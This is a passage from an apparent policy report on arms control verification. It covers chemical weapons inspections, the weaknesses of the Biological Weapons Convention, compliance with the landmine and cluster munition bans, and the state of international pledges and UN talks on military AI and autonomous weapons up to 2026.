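The rehearsals, like the European exercises and the work of the nuclear test experts, explain the inspection procedures better than they explain the agreement. The superpowers had their own reasons to give up the weapons. In 1985 Congress ordered the destruction of most of the ageing American stock, years before any treaty required it. The Gulf War of 1991 made Iraq's chemical weapons a more urgent worry than Moscow's, and that May President George H. W. Bush gave up the right to retaliate with chemical weapons. Negotiators finished the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) in 1992, states signed it in January 1993, and it took effect in April 1997.

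### Declarations, routine visits and challenges

The CWC set up the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, with its own inspectors. Each party had to declare any chemical weapons and production plants within 30 days, then destroy them while inspectors watched. Parties must also declare civilian plants that handle certain chemicals above set quantities. The treaty sorts these chemicals into three lists by their danger and ordinary uses, and inspectors visit plants that handle the most dangerous ones more often.

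Before the pandemic, the OPCW inspected about 240 industrial sites a year out of nearly 5,000 that were open to inspection. That is an average of about one visit per site every twenty years, although some sites were likely to be inspected far more often. Inspectors who visit a declared plant can confirm that its work matches the declaration, but they learn little about plants the government has not declared.

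Undeclared sites are subject to challenge inspections. Any party can ask the OPCW to inspect any place on another party's territory, and the accused state cannot refuse. The OPCW's executive council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its 41 members vote within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or outside the treaty. Under the nuclear test ban, by contrast, an inspection cannot begin until that treaty's executive council approves it.

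The host then has about five days from the first notice until it must let inspectors into the site. It can use managed access to protect secrets by removing confidential papers, covering equipment, switching off computers, limiting chemical analysis to the substances the treaty covers, or letting inspectors choose a few rooms at random instead of opening them all. If it withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that it is complying.

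No state has ever requested a challenge inspection under the CWC. The accuser has to name a place, and if inspectors find nothing there, the accused can claim that the OPCW has cleared it. Suppose a government is 60 per cent sure that a building holds banned weapons and sees an even chance that the host will remove them in time. Inspectors would have only a 30 per cent chance of finding them. The request might also expose an intelligence source and provoke a request in return. Governments used their inspections under the Stockholm Document within a year, partly because requests soon became routine and nobody took them as accusations. The CWC's drafters reserved challenge inspections for serious suspicion, and after almost thirty years without one, any request would cause a crisis.

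### What the inspectors achieved and missed

Eight states declared a total of 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons, more than nine-tenths of it held by Russia and the United States. Russia finished destroying its declared stock in September 2017 and the United States in July 2023, both long after the original 2007 deadline. The OPCW verified the destruction. The United States might well have destroyed its stock without the CWC, because of the 1985 law. The CWC mattered more in Russia, since the work was expensive and foreign governments helped to pay for it.

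A state's declaration of its chemical weapons may be incomplete. Libya joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2004 and declared its weapons, but after Muammar Gaddafi fell in 2011, the new government found chemical munitions that he had not declared. Syria joined in 2013, weeks after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus and the United States threatened air strikes. It declared about 1,300 tonnes, which other countries finished destroying in January 2016. UN and OPCW investigators found that Bashar al-Assad's forces nonetheless continued to use chemical weapons. OPCW experts also found so many gaps in Syria's declaration that they could never certify it as complete.

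In November 2017 Russia vetoed an extension of the joint UN–OPCW investigation that had blamed Syria for several attacks. The parties to the CWC voted the following June, over Russian objections, to let the OPCW identify attackers itself, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights. Both steps were possible because the CWC allows decisions by majority when consensus fails, but they did not disarm Assad. His government fell in December 2024, and its successor has let inspectors look for what he hid. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council* welcomed the destruction of 42 munitions in August 2026 and the return of Syria's rights.

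Russia is a harder case because it is powerful and still denies any wrongdoing. In March 2018, less than six months after the OPCW confirmed the destruction of Russia's declared stock, a Novichok nerve agent poisoned the former spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury. OPCW laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the substance. Britain blamed Russia but did not request a challenge inspection. The parties added Novichok agents to the treaty's lists in 2019, almost thirty years after Mirzayanov's disclosures.

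Dutch and German intelligence agencies said in July 2025 that Russian troops' use of tear gas and the choking agent chloropicrin in Ukraine had become "standard practice" (IDSA, 2025). The Kremlin called such accusations baseless. OPCW teams have found tear gas in samples that Ukraine supplied from the front, but had no mandate to say who used it.

### Why chemistry is easier to inspect

| | Biological Weapons Convention | Chemical Weapons Convention |
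|---|---|---|
| What states promised | Never to develop, make or keep the weapons | The same, and never to use them |
| What others can see | Voluntary annual returns, some of them secret | Compulsory declarations and routine inspections |
| Who can refuse | Any state can refuse a visit | Nobody, though hosts can restrict access |
| When it became binding | 1975 | 1997 |
| Whether it lasted | Still in force, despite a huge Soviet violation and unresolved accusations since | Still in force, with all declared stocks destroyed, but Syria used the weapons and others accuse Russia of doing so |

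Both treaties allow peaceful work with dangerous materials and forbid work with a hostile purpose. Inspectors can judge the purpose more easily for chemicals than for biological agents. An army fighting with chemical weapons needs large quantities of them, plants to make them, depots to store them and equipment to fill shells. The most dangerous chemicals have few civilian uses, so a laboratory test that finds one in the wrong place is strong evidence of a hostile purpose.

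A biological weapons programme does not need a large stockpile. Many of the organisms occur in nature, and hospitals and vaccine makers have good reasons to keep them. Vaynman and Volpe add that weapons work and civilian work often use the same equipment, and that the agents are microscopic. A government could hide a programme in a building with a real medical purpose, as the Soviet Union did.

This affects how far an inspector's finding can be trusted. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a country has 1,000 innocent plants and five that secretly work on weapons, and inspectors visit them all. In biology, they might find something suspicious at four of the five guilty plants but also at one innocent plant in twenty. Only 7 per cent of the 54 suspicious plants would then be guilty. In chemistry, if inspectors found the same four guilty plants but only one innocent plant in a thousand looked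 suspicious, 80 per cent of the suspicious plants would be guilty. Biological inspectors would therefore need to ask for much more information at each site, and honest companies would object.

Timing helped the CWC as well as technology. The treaty came after the Cold War ended and before American hostility to arms control treaties returned, and the US Senate approved it in April 1997 with only seven votes to spare. The chemical inspectors' clearest success was in the destruction of weapons that governments had declared, but no government has declared a current biological stock. A BWC inspectorate would therefore have to start by looking for undeclared weapons, the task that the OPCW has found hardest.

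### An AI proposal and a December deadline

The BWC still has no inspectorate to investigate accusations. Russia called a consultative meeting in September 2022 to accuse the United States of developing biological weapons in Ukraine. *U.S. Refutes Russia's Claims of Biological Weapons Development in Ukraine* (2022), an American account published by HSToday, reports that delegations from 89 countries attended and that American and Ukrainian experts gave detailed rebuttals. Russia then asked the Security Council for an investigation and won only China's support. Konstantin Vorontsov, a Russian foreign ministry official, repeated the accusation at the United Nations in October 2026. No evidence has confirmed it, but there were also no BWC inspectors to visit the laboratories and report on them.

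In September 2025 Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the BWC by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". This was surprising because the United States had resisted verification since 2001. Fluegel notes that Russia quickly called the idea "brilliant", and he thinks the parties should treat the speech as a political opening, whatever their view of the technology.

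The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026) is more sceptical. The White House published no plan, and American diplomats gave the working group in Geneva no paper explaining the system. At an American side event there on 15 December, Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, suggested that artificial intelligence (AI) could help states fill in their CBM returns, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He also said it could "possibly support eventual verification measures", but did not mention AI when he returned to verification at the end of his speech.

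DiNanno's list is more realistic than Trump's promise. Software that compared a hundred returns a year with scientific papers and trade records could provide the analysis that Shearer and colleagues say is lacking. It would be much worse at telling a defensive experiment from an offensive one, and searching more widely would flag more innocent laboratories. Other governments would want to know who had built it and what else it was collecting.

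A working group that the parties set up in 2022 runs the formal effort to strengthen the convention. It was due to finish in December 2025 but had agreed on only about half of its draft report. The annual meeting of the parties that followed lasted one day. UNODA's *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025) records that the parties reached no consensus on the rules of procedure, and CBW Events' *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations* (2025) attributes this to Russian objections.

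By the end of August 2026 delegations had agreed 93.5 per cent of the text, formally or informally, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). That included the whole section on CBMs and almost all the paragraphs on what future verification talks might cover. But none of the agreed paragraphs counts until the parties accept the whole report, so the figure overstates how close the group is to success. Disputes remain over trade restrictions and over whether later bodies must also work by consensus. Iran and Russia have raised objections in recent sessions, and the United States has questioned the phrase "legally-binding" in the passages on verification.

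The draft would set up another group, open to all parties, to develop measures for compliance and verification, possibly including binding ones. Even if the parties agreed to the whole draft, it would not create inspectors. The working group's last session is due on 7–11 December 2026, and a review conference follows in 2027. If the parties only begin a new process then, its results may have to wait until the next review conference in 2032.

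Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without agreement the whole process "risks imploding". CBW Events reports that a few delegates have begun to ask whether another forum could do more to control biological weapons. Guthrie suggests the Geneva Protocol of 1925. The protocol bans only the use of such weapons, so it could provide a basis for investigating attacks but not for inspecting laboratories.

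## Landmines and cluster munitions: binding bans with little inspection

The Soviet Union built a vast biological weapons programme while party to a treaty that banned such weapons but had no inspectors. Two later treaties also have no inspectors, but their members have complied much better. The Ottawa treaty of 1997 bans antipersonnel mines, which explode when a person steps on them or comes near. The Convention on Cluster Munitions of 2008 bans bombs, rockets and shells that open in the air and scatter bomblets, many of which fail to explode and lie in fields like mines. The two treaties are the main counterexample to the view that binding restraints need verification.

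### From moratoriums to the Ottawa treaty

Governments first dealt with mines in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose parties decide by consensus. One of its protocols restricted how armies could use mines but did not ban them. In the early 1990s, under pressure from campaign groups, some governments went further on their own. The United States stopped exporting antipersonnel mines in 1992, at first for a year. Other exporters followed, and in 1995 Belgium became the first country to ban antipersonnel mines by law. The CCW parties revised the mine protocol in May 1996 but could not agree on a ban.

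In October 1996 Canada hosted the governments that wanted a ban on anti-personnel mines. Its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised them by inviting them back in December 1997 to sign a treaty they had not yet negotiated. Austria supplied a draft. According to a chronology on the Swedish legal site lagen.nu, 97 governments agreed in Brussels in June 1997 to negotiate on that draft, and 89 states adopted the treaty in Oslo in September. The United States had asked for an exception for Korea, among other changes, and refused to sign when it did not get them.

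In the preamble to the United Nations' *Convention on the Prohibition of the Use, Stockpiling, Production and Transfer* of anti-personnel mines, the parties welcomed the measures states had already taken "both unilaterally and multilaterally". These earlier pledges had made it easier for some governments to sign, since those that no longer exported or used mines gave up little by joining. Other governments treated a pledge as an alternative to the treaty. The United States, which had adopted one of the first moratoriums, kept its pledge but did not join.

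Germany hosted a meeting on verification in Bonn in April 1997, where some governments called for detailed checks. Others replied that the treaty was essentially humanitarian and that a clear rule mattered more.

### The Oslo process

Cluster munitions followed a similar course ten years later. Belgium banned them in 2006 and Norway declared a moratorium, but that November the CCW parties would not agree to negotiate a treaty. Norway then invited willing governments to Oslo in February 2007. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues) identifies four ways the Oslo process differed from the CCW and recommends the same route for autonomous weapons.

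States committed themselves to a ban before they negotiated its terms. At the Oslo meeting, 46 governments promised a binding ban on cluster munitions that cause "unacceptable harm" to civilians. They set a deadline of the end of 2008, which made delay less useful as a tactic. Only states that had endorsed a further declaration could take full part in the final conference, in Dublin, so opponents of a ban could watch the negotiations but not obstruct them.

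The rules allowed a two-thirds majority to outvote a holdout. The Dublin conference adopted the cluster munitions treaty without a vote, but a government that expected to lose one had good reason to compromise. Campaign groups also attended the negotiations and could tell the public which delegations were asking for exceptions.

Delegations still won some exceptions. The convention does not cover certain weapons with only a few submunitions that can find a target and disable themselves. Several NATO governments also insisted on a provision that lets members fight alongside allies that use cluster munitions. Britain gave up its remaining cluster munitions during the conference, and 107 states adopted the text on 30 May 2008.

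A process open only to supporters of a ban can produce a stronger treaty, but it binds fewer states. The United States, Russia and China stayed out and continued to discuss cluster munitions in the CCW. The United States promoted a weaker protocol there that would have banned only cluster munitions made before 1980. About fifty states blocked it in 2011 because they thought it would make newer ones seem acceptable. Shaffer and Pollack would expect rival rules to compete in this way when powerful states disagree. Their argument also suggests that pledges are unlikely to lead to treaties under these conditions, yet here smaller states wrote two treaties without the strongest military powers.

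### What replaces inspection

A new member of the Ottawa treaty must report the type and quantity of its mine stocks within 180 days and update the report every April. It has four years to destroy its stocks and ten to clear mined land, although other members can extend the deadline for clearance. These reports resemble the annual returns under the Biological Weapons Convention, but they are compulsory and easier to judge. A state that declares a stock of mines after the deadline is violating the treaty, but other governments cannot tell from a list of laboratories whether a state has broken the biological convention.

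If one member doubts another, it can ask that state to explain within 28 days and can take the matter to a meeting of all the members. A majority can then send up to nine experts on 72 hours' notice, none of them from the accusing state. The host can use managed access to protect its secrets, as under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The members never sent a mission in the treaty's first twenty-five years. A state can also invite experts itself as a confidence-building measure, according to a guide by VERTIC, a British verification organisation. The cluster convention has similar reports and requests for clarification but no equivalent missions.

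Campaigners do most of the monitoring. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines has published *Landmine Monitor* every year since 1999, and a companion report has covered cluster munitions since 2010. Researchers compare official reports with photographs, casualty records and field evidence. Landmine Monitor (2025), for example, used Ukrainian social media to show that companies and individuals in Ukraine appeared to be making antipersonnel mines. The editors belong to the movement that promoted the treaties, but they have accused states that joined the treaties as well as states that did not.

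This method works much better for detecting use than for checking stockpiles. Mines and bomblets leave victims and fragments that anyone can photograph, but outsiders cannot confirm that a government has declared its whole stockpile. The official reports are also incomplete. Handicap International's *Wichtigste Erkenntnisse Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026) finds that only about half of the cluster convention's members regularly submit their annual updates and five have never submitted a first report.

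Coe and Vaynman's model helps explain why members accepted so little verification. In the earlier example, the new weapon was worth 4 units to the builder, and a deal required the monitor to detect about 27 per cent of attempts to cheat. If the weapon were worth only 1 unit, then even with no detection the expected gain from cheating would be 0.04, less than the expected loss of 0.09. A secret stock of antipersonnel mines is unlikely to change the military balance between two countries, so a member risks little by trusting another's report. Most members also had no reason to fear one another, which is not an assumption of the model.

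### What members did

By late 2025, 94 members of the Ottawa treaty had destroyed more than 55 million mines, according to Landmine Monitor. Greece and Ukraine still held stocks, although their deadlines had passed in 2008 and 2010. Under the cluster convention, 42 states have destroyed 1.49 million munitions containing 179 million submunitions, and no member has any declared stock left to destroy. Six members keep small numbers for research and training. International inspectors verified the destruction of chemical weapons, but outsiders did not verify most of the destruction under these two treaties, so the totals rest largely on what governments reported.

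Production has also fallen. More than 50 states once made antipersonnel mines, and 33 of them had joined the treaty by 2004, according to a draft review from the United Nations (2004). By 2025 Landmine Monitor listed 12 states, all outside the treaty, that made mines or had not ruled out doing so, and identified only four as likely to be actively producing or developing them. The equivalent list for cluster munitions has 18 states, all outside the convention that bans those weapons.

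No member of the Convention on Cluster Munitions is known to have used cluster munitions since 2008. The Ottawa treaty's record is slightly worse. Yemen admitted that its forces had laid mines in 2011, and in July 2025 Thailand accused Cambodia, another member, of laying them along their disputed border, which Cambodia denied. The most serious violation is Ukraine's. The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026) reports that *Landmine Monitor 2026* accuses Ukraine of making and using antipersonnel mines, some 3D-printed and some dropped by drones.

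### Outsiders and withdrawals

The United States, Russia and China belong to neither treaty, and much of the harm now occurs in countries outside them. Mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). Myanmar and Syria, both outside the Ottawa treaty, accounted for half of these casualties. Russia and Ukraine have both used cluster munitions in their war. Ukraine, which never joined the cluster convention, had 87 per cent of recorded cluster munition casualties in 2025.

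Until 2025 no state had left either treaty. Five have now left, and Lithuania has left both.

| State | Treaty | Gave notice | Withdrawal took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | Cluster munitions | September 2024 | 6 March 2025 |
| Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania | Landmines | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | Landmines | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | Landmines | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

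In May 2026, while fighting continued on its territory, Lebanon joined the Ottawa treaty and brought the membership to 162. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, writes that more countries have left the treaty than any other humanitarian disarmament treaty.

The governments leaving the Ottawa treaty cited Russia's invasion of Ukraine as their reason. Verification can show that members are complying, but Russia had never joined, so better inspection would not have reassured these governments.

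Ukraine could not leave in the same way. Under the Ottawa treaty, if a state is at war when its six months' notice ends, its withdrawal takes effect only after the war. In July 2025 Ukraine instead announced that it was suspending the treaty. Landmine Monitor calls this unlawful, because the treaty bans the weapon in all circumstances and has no provision for suspension. Ukraine has used mines even though the withdrawal rule keeps it legally bound by the treaty.

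The withdrawals are already affecting military plans. Poland intends to buy almost 15 million antipersonnel mines, and its prime minister, Donald Tusk, said it could mine its eastern border within 48 hours if a threat arose, according to the Russian news site Mail.ru. Finland plans to start making one million mines in 2028, about as many as it destroyed after joining the mine ban treaty in 2012. Mines are so cheap and simple that a country can replace its old stock within a few years, whereas leaving the treaty on conventional forces in Europe did not give Russia back the tanks it had destroyed.

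### A norm, or little need for the weapons?

Supporters of the treaties argue that they restrain states that never joined. Wan and colleagues write that the cluster convention has imposed "real reputational costs" on users, but they do not measure those costs. Some states outside the convention show some respect for the rule. In December 2025, 138 states voted for the annual UN resolution supporting the convention, including 25 that did not belong to it. Ukraine's military says it follows humanitarian law when it uses cluster munitions, according to The Straits Times' *Cluster bomb casualties near record, driven by war in Ukraine*. But Russia still calls cluster munitions lawful weapons, and the United States voted against the resolution for the first time.

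The American moratorium on exporting antipersonnel mines is the best example of restraint by a country outside the Ottawa treaty. It lasted from 1992 until late 2024, when Washington announced two transfers of these mines to Ukraine. The moratorium began five years before the treaty, so the treaty can at most have helped it last. The Trump administration reversed other American limits on mines in 2025. Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (2026) reports that American forces may have scattered antivehicle mines in Iran in March 2026, although the treaty does not ban that type.

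States outside the cluster munitions ban also showed less restraint once they had a use for the weapons. The United States announced at least seven transfers to Ukraine between July 2023 and October 2024, according to JURIST's *Human Rights Watch calls on nations to strengthen cluster munitions ban*. Israel said in 2020 that its last known manufacturer had stopped making cluster munitions. The National's *Wars in Ukraine and Middle East fuel casualties from cluster munitions* (2026) reports that Israel has since agreed to a three-year contract to produce them for the United States. The military or commercial benefit evidently outweighed any harm to the two countries' reputations.

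The strongest rival explanation for the treaties' success is that they mostly bound states with little need for the weapons. Only 42 of the cluster convention's 112 members have declared and destroyed a stockpile, so most had nothing to give up. The recent withdrawals from the Ottawa treaty also support this explanation. Of the eight members that shared a land border with Russia in 2024, five have withdrawn and Ukraine claims to have suspended the treaty. The other two are Norway, which still accepts it in full, and Belarus, which is Russia's ally.

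Members did give up something of value, and the rival explanation goes too far if it denies this. Germany and Britain together destroyed about 100 million submunitions, more than half the total, and British forces had used cluster munitions in Iraq only five years before the Dublin conference. At the time of the conference, the two countries' armies were preparing for distant operations among civilians, where unexploded bomblets were a liability, rather than for a Russian invasion. The weapons seemed dispensable to these governments when they joined the treaties, which then legally bound them to give the weapons up.

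That duty has not stopped most members that now feel directly threatened by Russia from withdrawing. Norway is the exception, but its border with Russia is short, remote and much easier to defend without mines than Poland's or Finland's.

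## Military AI: the pledges made so far and the measures attached to them

Since 2023 governments have made a series of voluntary pledges about military artificial intelligence (AI), none of which has become binding. Germany and Britain gave up their cluster munitions when their armies saw little need for them, but armed forces see a growing need for AI and are adopting it for work ranging from recruitment to early warning and the choice of targets. Most of the diplomacy concerns autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. The pledges also cover software that advises commanders and the systems that control nuclear weapons.

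### Declarations and summits

The Netherlands and South Korea organised the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague in February 2023. About sixty governments, including the United States and China, supported a "call to action" affirming that humans remain responsible for decisions when they use military AI. The organisers did not invite Russia.

At the same summit, the United States announced its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. The final version, from November 2023, lists ten measures, most of them good engineering and management practice. They include reviewing new weapons for legality, putting senior officials in charge of the most consequential uses, training operators, testing systems throughout their working lives and being able to switch off any that behave unexpectedly. By late 2024, 58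 states had endorsed the declaration, but China and Russia had not.

The declaration required little change from the United States, its sponsor. The Pentagon had ordered in 2012 that autonomous weapons must let commanders exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force, and had updated the order a month before the summit. Smaller states without such rules may have had more to do. Endorsing states promised to describe their commitment publicly, and in March 2024 they met in Maryland and set up working groups to compare their practices. Nobody has a right to check what they do. The governments that the United States most needed to reassure, or be reassured by, did not take part.

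The first version of the declaration also called on states to keep humans in control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States dropped that sentence before other governments endorsed the text. It reappeared in the "Blueprint for Action" of the second REAIM summit, held in Seoul in September 2024, which about sixty states supported, including the United States but not China. Two months later in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping nonetheless affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published the commitment in their accounts of the meeting.

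The 2024 Lima statement is narrower than the sentence the Americans had dropped, which also covered the information used to make the decision. If a president ordered a launch because software had wrongly identified an incoming attack, the Lima statement would still be satisfied, because a person had made the decision. There is no sign that either government had planned to let a machine decide, and the United States, Britain and France had already made a similar promise in 2022. The statement was still useful because China had not previously joined the United States in making such a promise.

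The third REAIM summit took place in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Only 35 of the 85 states present endorsed its text, and neither the United States nor China was among them. The text affirmed human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and encouraged testing, risk assessment and, where security allowed, sharing information about national oversight.

| Pledge | Who accepted it | Main commitment on human control |
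|---|---|---|
| REAIM call to action (February 2023) | About 60 states, including the United States and China | Humans remain responsible for decisions |
| Political Declaration (November 2023) | 58 states by late 2024, without China or Russia | Operators are trained and can switch systems off |
| REAIM blueprint (September 2024) | About 60 states, including the United States but not China | Humans control actions critical to nuclear decisions |
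| Biden–Xi statement (November 2024) | The United States and China | Humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| REAIM text (February 2026) | 35 of 85 states, without the United States or China | Humans remain responsible for AI-powered weapons |

The United States stopped supporting the REAIM texts after the change of president in January 2025, although the ideas in them had hardly changed. China accepted the vaguest of the three texts and declined the two more specific ones. Three summits are limited evidence, but they show no sign of states gradually accepting greater commitments, as European governments did on military exercises between 1975 and 1990.

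### Incidents at sea and between machines

Other proposals address the risk that military AI might start a war that nobody wants. In the 2021 CNAS paper on confidence-building measures (CBMs), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre worry about encounters between rival forces in contested places. A human crew can follow guidance such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war", but an autonomous vehicle follows its programming, even in a situation that its commander never imagined and would have handled differently. They note that drones have already been involved in incidents in the East and South China Seas, Syria and the Strait of Hormuz. They also fear that governments will cut short the testing of new systems in the belief that their rivals are doing the same.

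Suppose one navy programs its patrol boats to stay within 200 metres of any foreign vessel near a disputed reef, and another programs its boats to fire warning shots at any vessel that comes within 300 metres. Each rule might seem reasonable to the officers who approved it, but together they ensure that the boats' first meeting ends in gunfire. Neither navy would discover this in its own tests, because neither knows the other's rule.

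Horowitz and Scharre propose an agreement on incidents between autonomous systems, modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in May 1972. In the 1960s the two navies shadowed each other closely, pointed guns at each other and flew low over the other side's decks. In May 1967 an American destroyer collided with Soviet warships two days in a row in the Sea of Japan.

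The 1972 agreement regulated how both fleets behaved on the high seas but did not limit their size. Ships had to follow the international rules for avoiding collisions, and those watching the other side's ships had to stay far enough away not to endanger them. Crews could not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships, or shine searchlights at their bridges. Each side also had to give notice of activities at sea that would endanger ships or aircraft, normally three to five days ahead. Puscas counts the agreement among the bilateral measures that showed what confidence-building could do during the Cold War.

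The agreement needed no inspectors, because the crew that suffered a violation saw it happen and could photograph it. The navies passed complaints through their attachés, and naval officers met every year, even in the tense early 1980s, to go through the incidents, mostly out of public view. Dangerous encounters became less common, though both navies had a strong interest in protecting expensive ships and might have become more careful without an agreement. The agreement could not settle where ships were entitled to sail, and in February 1988 Soviet vessels deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea, in waters that Moscow regarded as its own.

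Rules for autonomous boats would be harder to write. The 1972 text could require commanders to use caution and leave the rest to their judgement, but a program needs a distance in metres. A rival that knows a boat always turns away at 300 metres can drive it away from a reef by steering towards it. Witnesses could not tell whether a human or a program had ordered a dangerous turn, and a government might blame its software for a deliberate provocation. But a navy that agreed to correct a fault in its software could do so on every boat at once instead of retraining hundreds of captains.

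The American and Chinese navies, the two most likely to need such rules, have struggled to keep up simpler arrangements. The two countries agreed in 1998 to hold regular talks on safety at sea, and in 2014 they adopted non-binding rules for encounters between their ships and aircraft. Chinese officers missed a scheduled meeting in December 2020, and Beijing cancelled the talks in 2022 after the American politician Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. The talks resumed in April 2024. By contrast, the Soviet and American navies kept meeting when relations were bad and the meetings mattered most.

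Horowitz and Scharre suggested other measures too, and governments have tried some of them.

| Proposal | How it would help | What governments have done |
|---|---|---|
| Talks between officials or outside experts | Each side learns how the other thinks about the risks | American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024; experts have met unofficially for longer |
| Public norms | States commit themselves to good practice | The Political Declaration and the REAIM texts |
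| Sharing methods of testing | Fewer unsafe systems reach the field | Limited exchanges among states that endorsed the declaration |
| Human control of nuclear launches | Software cannot start a nuclear war by itself | Pledges by the United States, Britain and France in 2022, and by the United States and China in 2024 |
| No uncrewed vehicles carrying nuclear weapons | A faulty or hijacked vehicle cannot carry a warhead | No agreement, and Russia is developing a nuclear-armed underwater drone |
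| Rules for incidents between autonomous systems | Encounters become more predictable | No agreement |
| Visible marks on autonomous vehicles | Others know what they are dealing with | No agreement |
| Areas closed to autonomous weapons | Fewer encounters in dangerous places | No agreement |

Governments have so far chosen measures that reveal little about their weapons and do not restrict where those weapons go. The proposals most like the 1972 agreement would change what happens when two forces meet, but they remain untested.

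The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), for which Puscas wrote, approached the subject as a question of diplomacy. She found many calls for CBMs on AI but no detailed multilateral discussion of what they should be. UNIDIR therefore drew up a list of possible measures, some narrow and some broad, and used a workshop and a survey to ask a group of states how acceptable and useful the measures would be. It offered the list to start a discussion and did not recommend any of the measures. Puscas thinks that early CBMs can help states agree on what terms mean. In 2013, for example, members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe decided to exchange lists of the terms they used about cyberspace, hoping eventually to produce a common glossary.

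### A step towards a treaty, or a substitute for one?

Puscas recorded in 2024 that states at the UN talks on autonomous weapons support confidence-building measures (CBMs) for different reasons. A group of governments that wanted a new protocol and the Non-Aligned Movement, which represents most developing countries, both warned that CBMs must not replace a binding instrument. Pakistan argued that CBMs are meaningful only as a complement to binding rules. Türkiye wanted to proceed step by step and give priority to CBMs. Russia discussed them as a contribution to collective security, without linking them to a treaty.

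Britain took a position in between, telling the talks in March 2023 that a binding instrument could not replace CBMs, that CBMs did not rule out such an instrument later, and that states would need CBMs to implement one. The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe supports the last point, because it adopted inspection procedures that had begun as CBMs.

Puscas observes that each government's statements on CBMs matched its general position in the talks. If CBMs displace treaties, their strongest supporters should be citing them as a reason to resist binding rules. Türkiye and Russia both resist such rules. Türkiye said in September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript, that the talks should not be a step towards a binding instrument. However, Russia's stated reason for opposing new rules is that existing humanitarian law already covers these weapons. It also expects the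 weapons to bring great advantages. The United States prefers national guidelines, according to The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*.

The simplest explanation is that these governments want the weapons and would oppose a treaty even if no one had proposed CBMs. They have also adopted so few CBMs for military AI that they have little to offer as a substitute for a treaty. The Non-Aligned Movement's warning may prove right later, but there is little evidence for it so far.

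### What the experts agreed in September 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose consensus rule had earlier prevented bans on landmines and cluster munitions. In 2023 they instructed a group of governmental experts to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", without prejudging its nature (UNODA, 2025). The group met for thirty days over three years under the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch. It finished in the early hours of 5 September 2026, after delegates agreed to continue past the end of the last scheduled day.

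In den Bosch summarised the result for the convention's members a week later. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the elements include:

- a description of a lethal autonomous weapon system
- a statement that international humanitarian law applies to such systems
- a requirement for control and human judgement, so that their use complies with the law
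- measures to reduce risk at each stage of a system's life
- measures on responsibility and accountability

His summary mentions neither CBMs nor verification, although Puscas notes that CBMs were on the group's timetable in 2023 and 2024. Risk reduction in these talks usually means steps a state takes with its own weapons, such as testing them or training their operators. These steps may make accidents less likely, but a neighbour learns of them only if the state chooses to disclose them.

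Negotiators spent much of the last week on the description. A December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), covered combinations of weapons and other components that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. Before the final text was adopted, In den Bosch stated for the record that the test is what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. A drone with an autonomous mode therefore falls within the description even if its makers expected people to fly it. The description excludes an attack on a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation, that the attackers have identified themselves. It does apply if they name only a type of target and let the system find examples.

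Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that in the final days, largely at the insistence of Russia and the United States, delegates removed references to the design and development of weapons, to ethics, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Traceability would have mattered for any later attempt at verification, since it means keeping records from which someone can reconstruct why a system attacked what it did. Austria complained to the other parties that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute, but it still called the elements a solid basis for negotiation.

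Türkiye tried to prevent the text from becoming binding by other means. In its statement, as transcribed by the United Nations, it accepted the report on the understanding that "must" refers only to obligations a state already has. It also said that its acceptance did not show that the elements were customary international law, and that nothing in them required states to share source code or training data. Without these reservations, a lawyer could have cited the consensus as evidence of what states believe the law requires, and an inspector might eventually have asked for the code.

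### The November mandate

By August 2026, 66 of the convention's parties were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups. By the end of the September session, 70 of the 128 parties were ready, as were six states outside the convention. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the review conference in November open negotiations.

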